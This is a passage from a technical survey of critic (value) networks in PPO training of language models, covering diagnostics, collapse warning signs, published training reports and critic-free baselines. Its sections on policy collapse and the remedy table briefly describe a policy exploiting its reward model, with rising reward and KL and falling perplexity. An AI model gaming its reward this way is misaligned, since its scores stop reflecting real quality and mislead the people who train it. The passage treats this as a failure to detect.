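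Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $v_{i,t}$ is the prediction at its token $t$, $\bar v_i$ is its average prediction, and $\bar v$ is the average over all tokens in the batch. The fraction is the share of the variation that lies between answers, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share within answers. During ordinary PPO training, the AUC rose while the share within answers fell, meaning the critic got better at distinguishing answers but worse at distinguishing steps. With SP³O, both the AUC and the share within answers rose.

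A critic can get a high AUC just by predicting how hard each prompt is, so a team that samples several answers per prompt should also compute AUC within each prompt. The share of variation within answers doesn't measure accuracy, and random noise raises it. It is most useful as a trend, and a steady fall is a good reason to run the sampling check.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, flattening adds noise to the policy's updates but no bias when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda < 1$, it can add both noise and bias.

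### Checking predictions by repeated sampling

The sampling check works because a language model can continue any partial text. It has five steps:

1. Save the current policy and critic, and select answers that this policy has just written, including some to prompts outside the training set.
2. Cut each answer at fixed fractions of its length and record the critic's prediction at each cut.
3. From each cut, generate independent continuations with the training run's temperature and length limit.
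4. Score the continuations and average the results.
5. Compare these averages with the predictions, first across answers and then within each answer.

Li and colleagues cut each of 64 answers at 19 points. They began with 128 continuations per cut and added more in batches of 64, stopping when the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 to either side or the total reached 256. This rule requires fewer continuations where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. When success and failure are equally likely, the interval still extends about 0.06 to either side after 256 continuations.

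This design takes too much compute for routine use. It requires 155,648 to 311,296 continuations, as many as the answers in 304 to 608 training batches of 512. A continuation is on average about half as long as a full answer, so the continuations use roughly as many tokens as 150 to 300 batches. Sampling throughout training takes even more compute in total. VinePPO's iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one, although VinePPO needed fewer iterations.

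A monitoring check can be far smaller because it needs the critic's average error, and a precise value for each partial answer is unnecessary. With 64 answers, five cuts and eight continuations per cut, the total is 2,560 continuations, which cost about as many tokens as two or three batches. For rewards of 0 or 1, let $\hat p$ be the success rate in $K$ continuations. The quantity

$$(V - \hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{K-1}$$

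is an unbiased estimate of the critic's squared error, because the second term removes the noise due to the small sample. Averaging it over all 320 cuts gives a usable figure.

One way to test for flattening is to center the sampled values and the critic's predictions by subtracting each one's average within each answer, then fit a line that predicts the centered values from the centered predictions. A slope near 1 means the changes in the critic's predictions within an answer are the right size. A slope well above 1 means the changes have the right direction but are too small, and a slope near 0 means they carry no information.

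With a learned reward model, the average score replaces the success rate, and the variance of the scores, divided by $K$, replaces the correction term. The program must also subtract the KL penalties on the continuation, since the critic's target includes them. Agents that use tools are harder to test because restarting a terminal task halfway requires restoring its text, files and running processes. A team that can't do this can test the critic only at the start of a task.

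### When the critic improves and the policy does not

A better critic may not help if the reward contains too little information, as in the 27-billion-parameter trials where EV improved but reward stayed flat. *T1* therefore recommends diagnosing the two networks separately, using EV for the critic and passed tests, completed tasks and held-out evaluations for the policy. When EV improves but reward does not, the difficulty of the tasks and the detail of the reward are worth checking before tuning the optimizer further.

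*T1* concludes that the largest improvements come only after the critic is well calibrated, but its main run is weak evidence for this. The benchmark score reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110, when EV was at its highest. However, the score had already risen from 49.4% to 56.2% in the first ten steps, nearly as large a gain as in all the later steps combined. EV and benchmark scores also both tend to rise during a successful run, so a single run in which they rise together is little reason to think that one causes the other.

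That run also shows why training reward cannot replace evaluation. Reward levelled off after about 50 steps, but the benchmark score kept improving.

### Signals of policy collapse

Because rising reward and smooth losses can hide a policy that exploits its reward model, Zheng and colleagues looked for better warning signs by comparing successful and failed PPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Three measurements taken from the policy distinguished them:

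- **KL divergence from the reference model.** It rose sharply in the run that collapsed.
- **Answer length.** The collapsed policy wrote longer answers to every kind of prompt.
- **Perplexity**, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It fell, which means that the policy had become very certain of a narrow way of writing.

None of these is a measure of quality. Longer answers are often a sign of progress in training on reasoning problems. In the main run of *T1*, the number of commands per task rose from about 10 to 21 as scores improved. In another of its campaigns, turns rose from 22 to 30 because a fault in the program that summarised earlier work made agents repeat tasks they had already finished. When answers get longer, it is therefore worth reading some of them before adding a length penalty.

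A run that is stable early in training can still collapse later. Zheng and colleagues found that tight clipping of rewards kept some runs stable for a while, but the same upward trends suggested that they would collapse with longer training. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, gave lasting stability. They recommend the KL penalty because the entropy penalty was very sensitive to its settings. They chose these signals from a small set of runs with one model size and mostly Chinese data. The thresholds will therefore not transfer to other setups, though the direction of change probably will.

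### From symptom to remedy

The table lists the easiest remedy first. Several symptoms can have more than one cause, so the confirming check should come before any change to the run.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV far below 0, correlation with returns high | Predictions on the wrong scale | Compare the spread of predictions and returns | Rescale the value head and fix the reward scale |
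| EV below 0, correlation near 0 | Cold or slow critic | Train the critic alone for a few batches and see whether EV rises | Use a group baseline until it does, then raise the critic's learning rate |
| Average prediction differs from average return | Shifted reward or changed KL penalty | Plot the difference by position in the answer | Correct the head's bias if the difference is uniform |
| EV falls while reward rises | Critic lags, or returns vary less | Plot the variances of errors and returns separately | Add a critic pass if the errors have grown |
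| EV high in training but low on new prompts, or value loss jumps with each batch | Memorisation or stale targets | Measure EV on unseen prompts before each update | Make fewer critic passes |
| EV steady, variation within answers shrinking | Value flattening | Run the small sampling check | Try the value loss at a few fixed points |
| Critic's gradient norm jumps | New head, or unstable layers below it | Log the head and backbone norms separately | Reduce the head's initial scale or freeze the unstable layers |
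| Answers shorten soon after the start | Critic undervalues unfinished text | Compare predictions and returns early in the answers | Set the policy's $\lambda$ to 1 and pretrain the critic for longer |
| EV rises, reward stays flat | Reward too sparse or tasks too hard | Count the prompts whose answers all earn the same reward | Change the task mix or reward partial progress |
| Reward and KL rise, perplexity falls, answers grow alike | Policy exploits the reward model | Have people compare new answers with earlier ones, without knowing which is which | Return to an earlier checkpoint and strengthen the KL penalty |

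Most of this logging takes almost no computation, because PPO already produces the values, returns and token probabilities. Storing four numbers per token for a run the size of *T1*, with 512 answers of about 18,000 tokens each, takes roughly 150 megabytes per step, or 16 gigabytes over 110 steps.

Staff time is the larger burden, and these figures are rough estimates. An engineer who knows the training code might need three to five days to add the basic measurements and test them on small examples with known results. The sampling check could take another week, or longer if the program has to restore a tool environment. During a run, someone should spend about half an hour a day on the plots and half a day on each sampling check. The sampling check is worth doing after critic pretraining, about a third of the way through the run, and near the end. Comparing 100 pairs of answers takes one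 person about five hours at three minutes per pair.

Automatic alerts are worth the extra day or so they take to build. Steps in *T1* lasted about an hour, and the program saved the weights every ten steps, so a fault that begins in the evening can waste a night of computation on a cluster that holds two 122-billion-parameter networks. Reasonable first triggers are an EV below zero for five consecutive batches, an average prediction that differs from the average return by more than half the standard deviation of the returns, and a change of more than 25% in answer length within ten steps. The team can adjust these limits after its first healthy run.

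## What published training reports disclose

Most published evidence about critics comes from experiments that vary one or two settings. Reports on finished models instead describe what a laboratory was willing to use on a model it meant to release. These reports are easy to misread because some laboratories publish critic experiments on a model but train its release version without a critic.

### Learned reward models, 2019 to 2024

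*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's first project of this kind, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 whose policy and critic shared every layer. Its best-known failure came from a code change, not the critic. The change flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write the sexually explicit text that annotators were told to rate lowest. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. Monitoring the critic would not have helped, because a critic learns a flipped reward as easily as the intended one, with the same explained variance (EV).

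In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network and initialized it from the reward model. InstructGPT did the same, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. This saved compute and made policies of different sizes easier to compare. OpenAI had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made such a model a poor starting point for a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues write that critics in this period were typically copies of the language model with a scalar value head, but the critic for the largest InstructGPT policy was about one twenty-ninth of the policy's size.

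Unlike most reports, the InstructGPT report also gives a policy learning rate above which training failed. In a sweep with the smaller policies, without pretraining data mixed in, every run with a rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. The critic's learning rate for those policies was $9 \times 10^{-6}$, so the runs may have failed because the policy began to change as fast as its critic. However, a high learning rate can also make a policy diverge when its critic is sound.

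Venkatraman and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which concentrates on the reward model. In one experiment, Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, let the policy optimise one, and used the other as a check. The two scores diverged during training. The gap between them measures how far the policy exploits its reward model, which can happen however accurate the critic is.

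DeepMind trained Sparrow, its 70-billion-parameter dialogue model, with A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm without PPO's clipped ratio. The policy and critic shared the model's top 16 layers. DeepMind found that the choice of algorithm mattered less than low-level details such as numerical data types, the training prompts, and the rewards.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives the learning rate ($10^{-6}$), the batch size (512), the clipping threshold (0.2), the KL coefficients and the number of iterations (200 to 400), but it does not describe the critic's size, starting weights or targets. A team trying to reproduce the training would have to guess these details.

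#### Pausing the policy

Two reports from Chinese laboratories describe a period in which only the value model trains. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba's team held the policy fixed for the first 50 steps so that the value model could adapt to whichever reward model was in use. They clipped the value loss at 0.15 and set the value model's learning rate to five times the policy's.

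The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also describes pausing policy updates for 50 iterations. The critic started from the reward model without its final layer, so the value head was new. The team turned off value clipping and advantage normalisation and reported that training was still stable. The Qwen team, by contrast, clipped values for stability, and neither report isolates the effect of clipping.

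The InternLM2 team also found that a critic initialized from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations than one initialized from the supervised model. After about 20 iterations its loss was lower, and the policy later earned more reward. The early disadvantage fits Yuan and colleagues' warning that a reward model is poorly prepared for unfinished text. It was shorter than the 50-iteration pause, so a team that pretrains the critic may get the benefit of the reward model's weights without the early disadvantage.

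The benefit of starting the critic from the reward model probably depends on the kind of reward. Such a critic already represents much of what determines the reward model's scores. If a program checks the final answer instead, the preferences the reward model learned are less relevant. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used PPO with program-checked answers in its last stage, but started the critic from a reward model trained on human preferences. This gave better benchmark scores than starting the critic from the policy. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short by later standards, so a bias against unfinished text could do less harm.

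### Long answers and agents, 2025 and 2026

As answers grew longer, the reports began to describe the critic as a problem to solve. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) covers a model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token. The Seed team reported that reinforcement learning for reasoning models often crashes and that two runs can differ by as much as 10 points. Their recipe includes value pretraining on answers from a fixed policy and separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. These methods come from VC-PPO and VAPO, which ByteDance researchers had tested on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The VC-PPO and VAPO papers describe the critic in detail for that smaller model, but the production report omits the critic's size and learning rate.

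*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), by contrast, kept PPO as plain as possible. It trained base models of up to 32 billion parameters with rewards from checking their answers, no KL penalty, and $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. The critic was a separate copy of the base model with a randomly initialized head and no pretraining phase. At $\lambda = 1$, the untrained critic only added noise, which could average out over the 8,192 answers in each iteration. This probably explains why the training could tolerate a critic that had not been pretrained.

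#### GLM-5.2 and its use of SAO

The clearest case of a developer returning to a critic for a large production model is GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns at Z.ai, state that the company used SAO in the agent training of this model, which they say has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

The paper by Hou and colleagues contains no critic settings or curves for GLM-5.2. Its learning rates, EV plots and ablations all come from a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on mathematics with Python and on software tasks. It is unclear how much of this setup Z.ai kept for GLM-5.2, which is 25 times the size. Hou and colleagues changed the token filter even between their two kinds of task, discarding tokens with probability ratios outside 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and outside 0.2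 to 4 for software.

There are two published explanations of why Z.ai changed algorithm. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that earlier GLM models learned with GRPO, but GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces. One attempt might have three pieces and another five, and their second pieces would start from different situations, so a group average is a poor baseline for either. A critic can predict a value from each piece's own context. Hou and colleagues emphasise that a group must wait for its slowest attempt, and by then the policy has changed since it generated the others. Neither explanation is that critics predict reward especially well.

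SiliconANGLE reported that Z.ai built the training stack for its next model, GLM-5.3, on SAO and slime, an open-source training framework. The report on the earlier model, *GLM-5* (2026), came out five months before the SAO paper, so it cannot supply the missing settings.

#### MiniCPM's JustRL II

The much smaller MiniCPM5 family also switched from training without a critic to training with one. MiniCPM5-1B used THUNLP's *JustRL*, a deliberately simple recipe without a critic, in May 2026. For MiniCPM5-2B, the MiniCPM RL Team kept the groups of eight answers but added a critic, because it considered one average per group too coarse to assign credit over answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

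The critic is initialized from the policy. OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the page for the starting checkpoint, adds that the team set the value head's bias to the pass rate of the training problems, so the first predictions are close to the average reward. The average reward of each group of eight answers is a rough estimate of the prompt's true value, so it can be used to test the critic without sampling more answers. The team based its diagnostics on these groups.

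JustRL II's published comparison may not isolate the effect of the critic. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from about 61% to 81% by step 334 with the critic, while a critic-free baseline levelled off at 74% around step 150. According to a figure caption, the two runs used the same data and compute. But the baseline that the team diagnoses in detail, which also rose from 61% to 74%, used the original pool of roughly 100,000 problems. JustRL II trained on the 32,412 problems that remained after the team checked the labels and removed problems that the model always solved. If both descriptions refer to one baseline run, the seven-point gap also includes the effect of cleaner data.

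#### T1's unsuccessful campaigns

*T1* is the most informative of the recent reports because Tencent's team also describes the training that did not work. The first large campaign used a critic with no warm-up and an all-or-nothing reward. It raised the base model's score on a terminal benchmark from 43.8% to 47.2%, still below the 49.4% that supervised training alone had reached. The second campaign started from the supervised model, with a warmed-up critic and a reward for each passed check, and reached 59.9%. The third used a filtered set of 15,000 tasks and reached 64.0%.

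The critic's warm-up cannot explain the last of these gains, because both later campaigns used it. Between the first and second campaigns, the starting policy, the tasks, the reward and the critic all changed. The team acknowledges that it has not isolated the effect of the reward, and it has not isolated the effect of the critic either.

#### Reports without a critic

Other leading developers of open models train without a critic on checkable problems. Shen and colleagues cite the 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6 as examples. A strong reasoning model therefore does not require a critic. The citations cover only training on checkable problems, so other stages of each model's training may have used a critic.

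The same list includes the report on Intern-S2-Preview, whose 35-billion-parameter model Shen and colleagues used for their critic experiments. They work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the Intern models. The laboratory has described a critic in production in 2024 (InternLM2), critic-free training in 2026 (Intern-S2-Preview), and then experiments that add a critic to the newer model. Those experiments show that a critic can work on Intern-S2, but not that the released Intern-S2 models learned from one. *LE CRITIQUE* likewise does not describe how Mistral AI trains its own models. All three authors list Mistral as an affiliation, but their experiments use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

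### The reports side by side

In the table, "learned" means that a reward model supplied the reward, and "checked" means that a program did. The table gives a single value of $\lambda$ or a single learning rate where the report does. The last three rows are experiments on existing models.

| Report | Reward | Critic and its starting weights | Critic-only training | $\lambda$, policy / critic | Learning rate, policy / critic | Critic diagnostics | Instability admitted |
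|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Learned | Shares all layers with the policy | not stated | 0.95 in its code | One rate for both | not stated | Reward with flipped sign |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Learned | Separate, from reward model | not stated | 0.95 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | Reward with shared and separate critics | Early value updates can damage a shared policy |
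| InstructGPT, 2022 | Learned | Separate, 6B, from reward model | not stated | not stated | Swept / 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 175B | not stated | 175B reward models; high learning rates |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Learned | not stated | not stated | not stated | 10⁻⁶ | not stated | not stated |
| Qwen, 2023 | Learned | Separate; size and start not stated | 50 steps | not stated | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | not stated | not stated |
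| InternLM2, 2024 | Learned | Separate, from reward model, new head | 50 iterations | 0.99 | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Loss from two starting points | High early critic loss |
| Tulu 3, 2024 | Checked | Separate, from reward model | not stated | 0.95 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (8B), 10⁻⁷ (70B) | Scores from two starting points | Large drift from the initial policy lowered average scores |
| Seed1.5-Thinking, 2025 | Both | Size and start not stated | Yes; length not stated | 0.95 or length-adaptive / 1 | not stated | not stated | Crashes; 10-point gaps between runs |
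| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2025 | Checked | Separate, from base model, new head | None | 1 / 1 | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Values on repetitive text | $\lambda$ of 0.95 did worse |
| GLM-5.2, in Hou and colleagues, 2026 | not stated | Size and start not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *T1*, 2026 | Checked | Separate, 122B, from an earlier warm-up run | Two batches after the warm-up run | 1 / 1 | 10⁻⁶ / 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | EV throughout | Cold critic; failed campaigns |
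| JustRL II, on OpenBMB's page, 2026 | Checked | From policy, bias set to pass rate | Left to the team's post | Length-adaptive for the policy | Left to the team's post | Left to the team's post | Left to the team's post |
| Experiment: Yue and colleagues, 2025 | Checked | From reward model | 50 steps | Length-adaptive / 1 | 10⁻⁶ / 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Scores with parts removed | Collapse of plain PPO |
| Experiment: Hou and colleagues, 2026 | Checked | From fine-tuned model | Yes; amount not stated | Length-adaptive / 1 | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | EV, gradient norms | Large critic gradients; collapsed baselines |
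| Experiment: Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Checked | New head; frozen attention | Two passes over saved answers | Length-adaptive / 1 | 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁶ | EV, loss, gradient norms | Early gradients dominated by the head |

Teams began putting the critic in a separate network from the policy early on. Among the reports that describe the arrangement, only the 2019 project and DeepMind's models shared trainable layers between the two. Teams later changed the critic's starting weights. When a program supplies the reward, there may be no reward model to copy, so most recent teams start the critic from the language model they already have.

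The values of $\lambda$ rose with answer length, from 0.95 for summaries of a few dozen tokens to 0.99 for InternLM2's chat replies. In every long-reasoning or agent report that gives a value for the critic, it is 1. For the policy, some teams use 1 and others use a length-adaptive rule.

#### The same learning rates, different speeds

Five reports use the same learning rates, $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic. They cover learned and checked rewards, short and very long answers, and models from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. Five teams are unlikely to have reached identical numbers through separate tuning. Later teams probably copied earlier ones, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the setting than if each team had found it independently.

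The shared ratio also hides large differences in how fast the critics can learn, because the number of updates matters too. A better measure of relative speed is

$$\frac{\text{critic learning rate} \times \text{critic updates}}{\text{policy learning rate} \times \text{policy updates}},$$

counted over the same batch. Shen and colleagues make two critic passes for each policy pass, which gives a relative speed of 10, and Hou and colleagues' settings give the same figure. Open-Reasoner-Zero makes 12 critic updates for each policy update, so its relative speed is 60. Yue and colleagues' is about 2 if both networks make the same number of updates, and on the same assumption *T1*'s is 15.

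The critic's learning rate varied thirtyfold among successful runs, which suggests that the exact value is not critical. Open-Reasoner-Zero succeeded with a higher rate than any the *T1* team tried, but each of its batches held 64 answers to every prompt, which makes noise in the returns less of a danger. A critic that sees one answer per prompt could overfit at that learning rate.

#### Fifty steps of what?

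The Qwen, InternLM2 and VAPO teams all trained the critic alone for 50 steps or iterations, but the amount of data per step varied. The VAPO team sampled 8,192 answers per step, so 50 steps would supply about 410,000. The InternLM2 team used roughly 200,000 prompts over 400 iterations, or about 25,000 in 50 iterations. The *T1* critic was trained on one attempt at each of 14,601 tasks, although those attempts were much longer than chat replies. The Qwen report does not give a batch size, so its total can't be estimated.

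Hou and colleagues argue that far more data than usual is essential for value pretraining, but they do not report the size of their own dataset or results for different sizes. A team trying to reproduce their method would have to guess how much data to use. They also list a "10-step warmup period" for the critic without specifying whether the policy was paused or the critic's learning rate was rising.

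#### Explained variance depends on the filter

EV is the most common critic diagnostic in the recent reports, but the final figures from Shen and colleagues show why ranking critics by it would be a mistake. They trained each model in two ways, with several answers per prompt and with one.

| Model | EV, several answers per prompt | EV, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.45 |
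| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 0.37 | 0.67 |

In all three cases, EV is lower in the runs that sample several answers per prompt. One likely cause is that those runs discard every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In the earlier example, where half the prompts have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%, the highest EV possible from the prompt alone is 0.64. With eight answers per prompt, the filter removes 43% of the groups, and the success rates among the remaining answers are about 82% and 18%. The highest possible EV then falls to 0.42. If Shen and colleagues computed EV after filtering, this effect could explain much of the gap even if the critics were equally good.

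Reports also define EV differently. In a separate comparison of policy losses, Shen and colleagues report an "actor-target EV" of 0.72 to 0.78. The policy's targets use a $\lambda$ below 1, which can raise the figure. *T1* measures EV against observed rewards, but its reward depends partly on how many checks a task has. None of these numbers is directly comparable with the 0.7 to 0.9 that Kazemnejad and colleagues found on mathematics. Shen and colleagues give no final EV for their 397-billion-parameter run, the largest run in the table with published critic settings.

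### How far to trust the comparison

The table shows what has worked at least once, but it is weaker evidence of what works best, because rewards, answer lengths, model sizes and starting policies all change from row to row, usually together. For example, critic pretraining became more elaborate in the same years that answers grew from dozens of tokens to tens of thousands. The reports therefore cannot show how much a team with short answers and a learned reward model would gain from the newer recipes. Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not transfer to smaller models or to RLHF outside agent tasks.

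The Seed team's 10-point gaps are larger than most differences that papers attribute to individual critic settings, yet few teams repeat a full run. Yue and colleagues ran their complete method three times, and Venkatraman and colleagues used two or three seeds per setting. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues systematically measured variation between training runs.

Evaluation adds its own uncertainty. The *T1* benchmark has 89 tasks, and the team considers a spread of about three tasks normal across repeated evaluations of one checkpoint. The program that connects a model to the terminal can affect the score more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% with the program that *T1* used and 70.1% with another.

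Published reports mostly omit failed runs. A team that tried a critic, saw it collapse and switched to GRPO has little reason to publish the attempt, and its final report would describe only GRPO. The table therefore cannot show how often critics fail. The work behind the *T1* report's single headline score included three large PPO campaigns, several trials at 27 billion parameters and one run with GRPO, which suggests how much other reports usually leave out. The *T1* team also chose to disclose the cold critic's poor start, which readers would not otherwise know about.

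Reports can also misstate their own settings, as the two conflicting learning-rate ratios in *T1* show. The *T1* report also lists unresolved records, including which runs used a length-adaptive advantage, so the $\lambda$ of 1 in the table may not apply to every campaign. In Hou and colleagues' results, the untrained model with Python and the fine-tuned model without it have identical scores on two benchmarks (14.6% and 17.3%) but very different scores on the other two. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Such slips do not undermine the main findings, but released code, where it exists, is a safer source for settings.

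The rows are not fully independent either. The *T1* team built its system on slime, which *GLM 5*, the code page for Z.ai's models, describes as the GLM team's reinforcement learning framework. Hou et al. and Shen et al. both took the length-adaptive rule from Yue et al. Shared code and borrowed defaults make agreement between reports less surprising, and an error in a common framework could affect several of them.

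A few more lines in each report would remove much of this uncertainty:

- the number of answers used to train the critic before the policy began to learn
- the number of critic and policy updates per batch, with both learning rates
- the value of $\lambda$ for each network
- the returns used to compute EV, and whether a filter had already removed some answers
- the number of full runs started, and how many of them failed

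Closed laboratories once published some of the best information of this kind, as the first rows of the table show. That changed with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which explicitly withheld the training method. Many closed models now come with system cards, but these deal mainly with capabilities, risks and safeguards, so the absence of a critic from a card is no evidence about whether the laboratory used one. The published record of the past three years therefore comes largely from developers of open models, many of them Chinese, and their choices may differ from those behind the strongest closed models.

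## Keeping, shrinking, freezing or dropping the critic

Even a critic that predicts well may not be worth the memory and computing time it takes. Several leading laboratories instead use an average of rewards as the baseline. Some researchers keep a critic but make it smaller, train it in advance and freeze it, or give it information that the policy lacks.

### Memory and time

The two 122-billion-parameter networks in *T1* take turns on the same devices, and each has to fit by itself into 95 GiB of memory per device. Training the critic alone worked, but the first joint update ran out of memory during the critic's turn. The device had already filled more than 95% of its memory and needed less than 1% more.

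The team then calculated that training needs 18 bytes of memory per weight, with 6 for the weight and its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's running statistics. Each network therefore needs about 2.2 terabytes across all devices, before activations (the intermediate results that training has to store). For the expert layers, the optimizer's share is 12 × 116.0 billion bytes divided by the number of devices, or about 22 GB each on 64 devices, however the experts are distributed. The team could still save memory elsewhere, for example by splitting long answers across devices.

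A frozen 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes. Ordinary RLHF with four networks of equal size therefore needs 18 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 40 bytes per parameter, and dropping the critic leaves 22, a saving of 45%. The real saving is smaller, because activations and text generation also take memory.

The critic also takes time. Shen and colleagues report that their actor-critic method, S3AC, needs 27% to 40% more time per policy step than their critic-free baseline. How much a critic slows training depends on whether generating answers or training on them is the bottleneck. In *T1*, generating a batch took about 16 minutes and training on it about 41, so the critic added work to the slower stage. If generation is slower and runs on separate processors, the critic can train while answers are being generated.

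### Baselines without a critic

Suppose the policy writes $K$ answers to one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these rewards, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ those of the whole batch. Three common methods compute the advantage of answer $i$ as follows:

$$\text{GRPO: } \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{RLOO: } \hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad \text{REINFORCE++: } \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}.$$

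RLOO, the leave-one-out method that *Back to Basics* applied to RLHF, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO also includes the answer's own reward in the average. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this only multiplies the advantage by $(K-1)/K$, so the important difference between the two is GRPO's division by $\sigma$. REINFORCE++ needs only one answer per prompt.

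The table compares them on a batch of two prompts with four answers each. One answer to the hard prompt and three to the easy prompt succeed. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Answer | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard prompt | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failure on the hard prompt | −0.58 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Success on the easy prompt | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
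| Failure on the easy prompt | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

REINFORCE++ penalises an expected failure as heavily as a surprising one, whereas a critic makes it possible to distinguish the two using a single answer. Shen and colleagues examined long failed answers, all with a reward of −1, and found that the average advantage calculated with a critic was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones.

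GRPO's division by $\sigma$ is riskier with a learned reward model. Two answers with scores of 4.50 and 4.51 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 5. RLOO gives them −0.01 and 0.01, so a meaningless difference in scores has little effect.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. For a group of $K$ answers and a success rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight have equal rewards. Group methods also give every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a proof fails, its sound first half becomes less likely along with the mistake that follows it.

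A group also has to wait for its slowest answer, because cancelling slow attempts, as *T1* does, would remove answers needed for the comparison. Grouping reduces the variety of tasks too, since 512 attempts cover 512 tasks with one attempt each but only 64 tasks in groups of eight.

Hou and colleagues tried averaging the last eight rewards for each prompt, which requires neither groups nor a critic. The resulting model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, compared with 80.4% and 53.3% before reinforcement learning. Their critic-based method, SAO, scored 17.5 and 19.5 points higher than the averaging method. Averaging probably did worse because each prompt comes up only occasionally, so its last eight rewards come mostly from much older policies.

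Larger groups leave less for a critic to improve. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the RLOO advantage is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p),$$

and a critic that knows the prompt's exact success rate but nothing about the answer would reduce it to $p(1-p)$. That removes half the variance for groups of two, an eighth for groups of eight and only 3% for groups of 32. With large groups, a critic is useful only if it can distinguish between points within an answer.

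### Head-to-head results

Most direct comparisons favour the critic, with one strong exception. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell when they added a critic to their GRPO-based method. They were training an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The table gives the main comparisons, all with automatically checked rewards.

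| Study | Model and test | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 35B, seven benchmarks, eight answers per prompt | 80.5 | 76.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | 397B, five benchmarks, eight answers per prompt | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35B, seven benchmarks, one answer per prompt | 80.9 | 70.4 |
| *T1* | 122B, terminal tasks, step 10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| Hou and colleagues | 30B, AIME 2025 with Python | 97.3 | 93.5 |
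| Hou and colleagues | 30B, software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 8B diffusion model, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.7 | 90.3 |

#### S3AC

The baseline in the first two rows is a strong version of GRPO that shares most of S3AC's safeguards and adds a control on the policy's entropy. However, the lead of 4.1 points at 35 billion parameters includes a second use of the critic. Before generating answers, S3AC estimates each prompt's success rate $\hat p$ from the critic's prediction and earlier results, and accepts the prompt with probability

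$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 4\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

Prompts of medium difficulty are therefore the most likely to enter the batch, and fewer groups are uniform. Without this selection, S3AC scored 79.0 and its lead fell to 2.6 points. In the 397-billion-parameter run, which did not use selection, the lead was 2.2 points. These smaller leads are better estimates of what the critic's advantages contribute, but they come from single runs, and comparing methods at equal numbers of steps favours the slower one.

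S3AC's 10.5-point lead with one answer per prompt is harder to interpret. REINFORCE++ improved at first and then collapsed, so its score of 70.4 is the peak of an unstable run. S3AC also depended on a large batch here. With 4,096 answers per batch instead of 8,192, it scored 76.9 with prompt selection and 74.4 without it.

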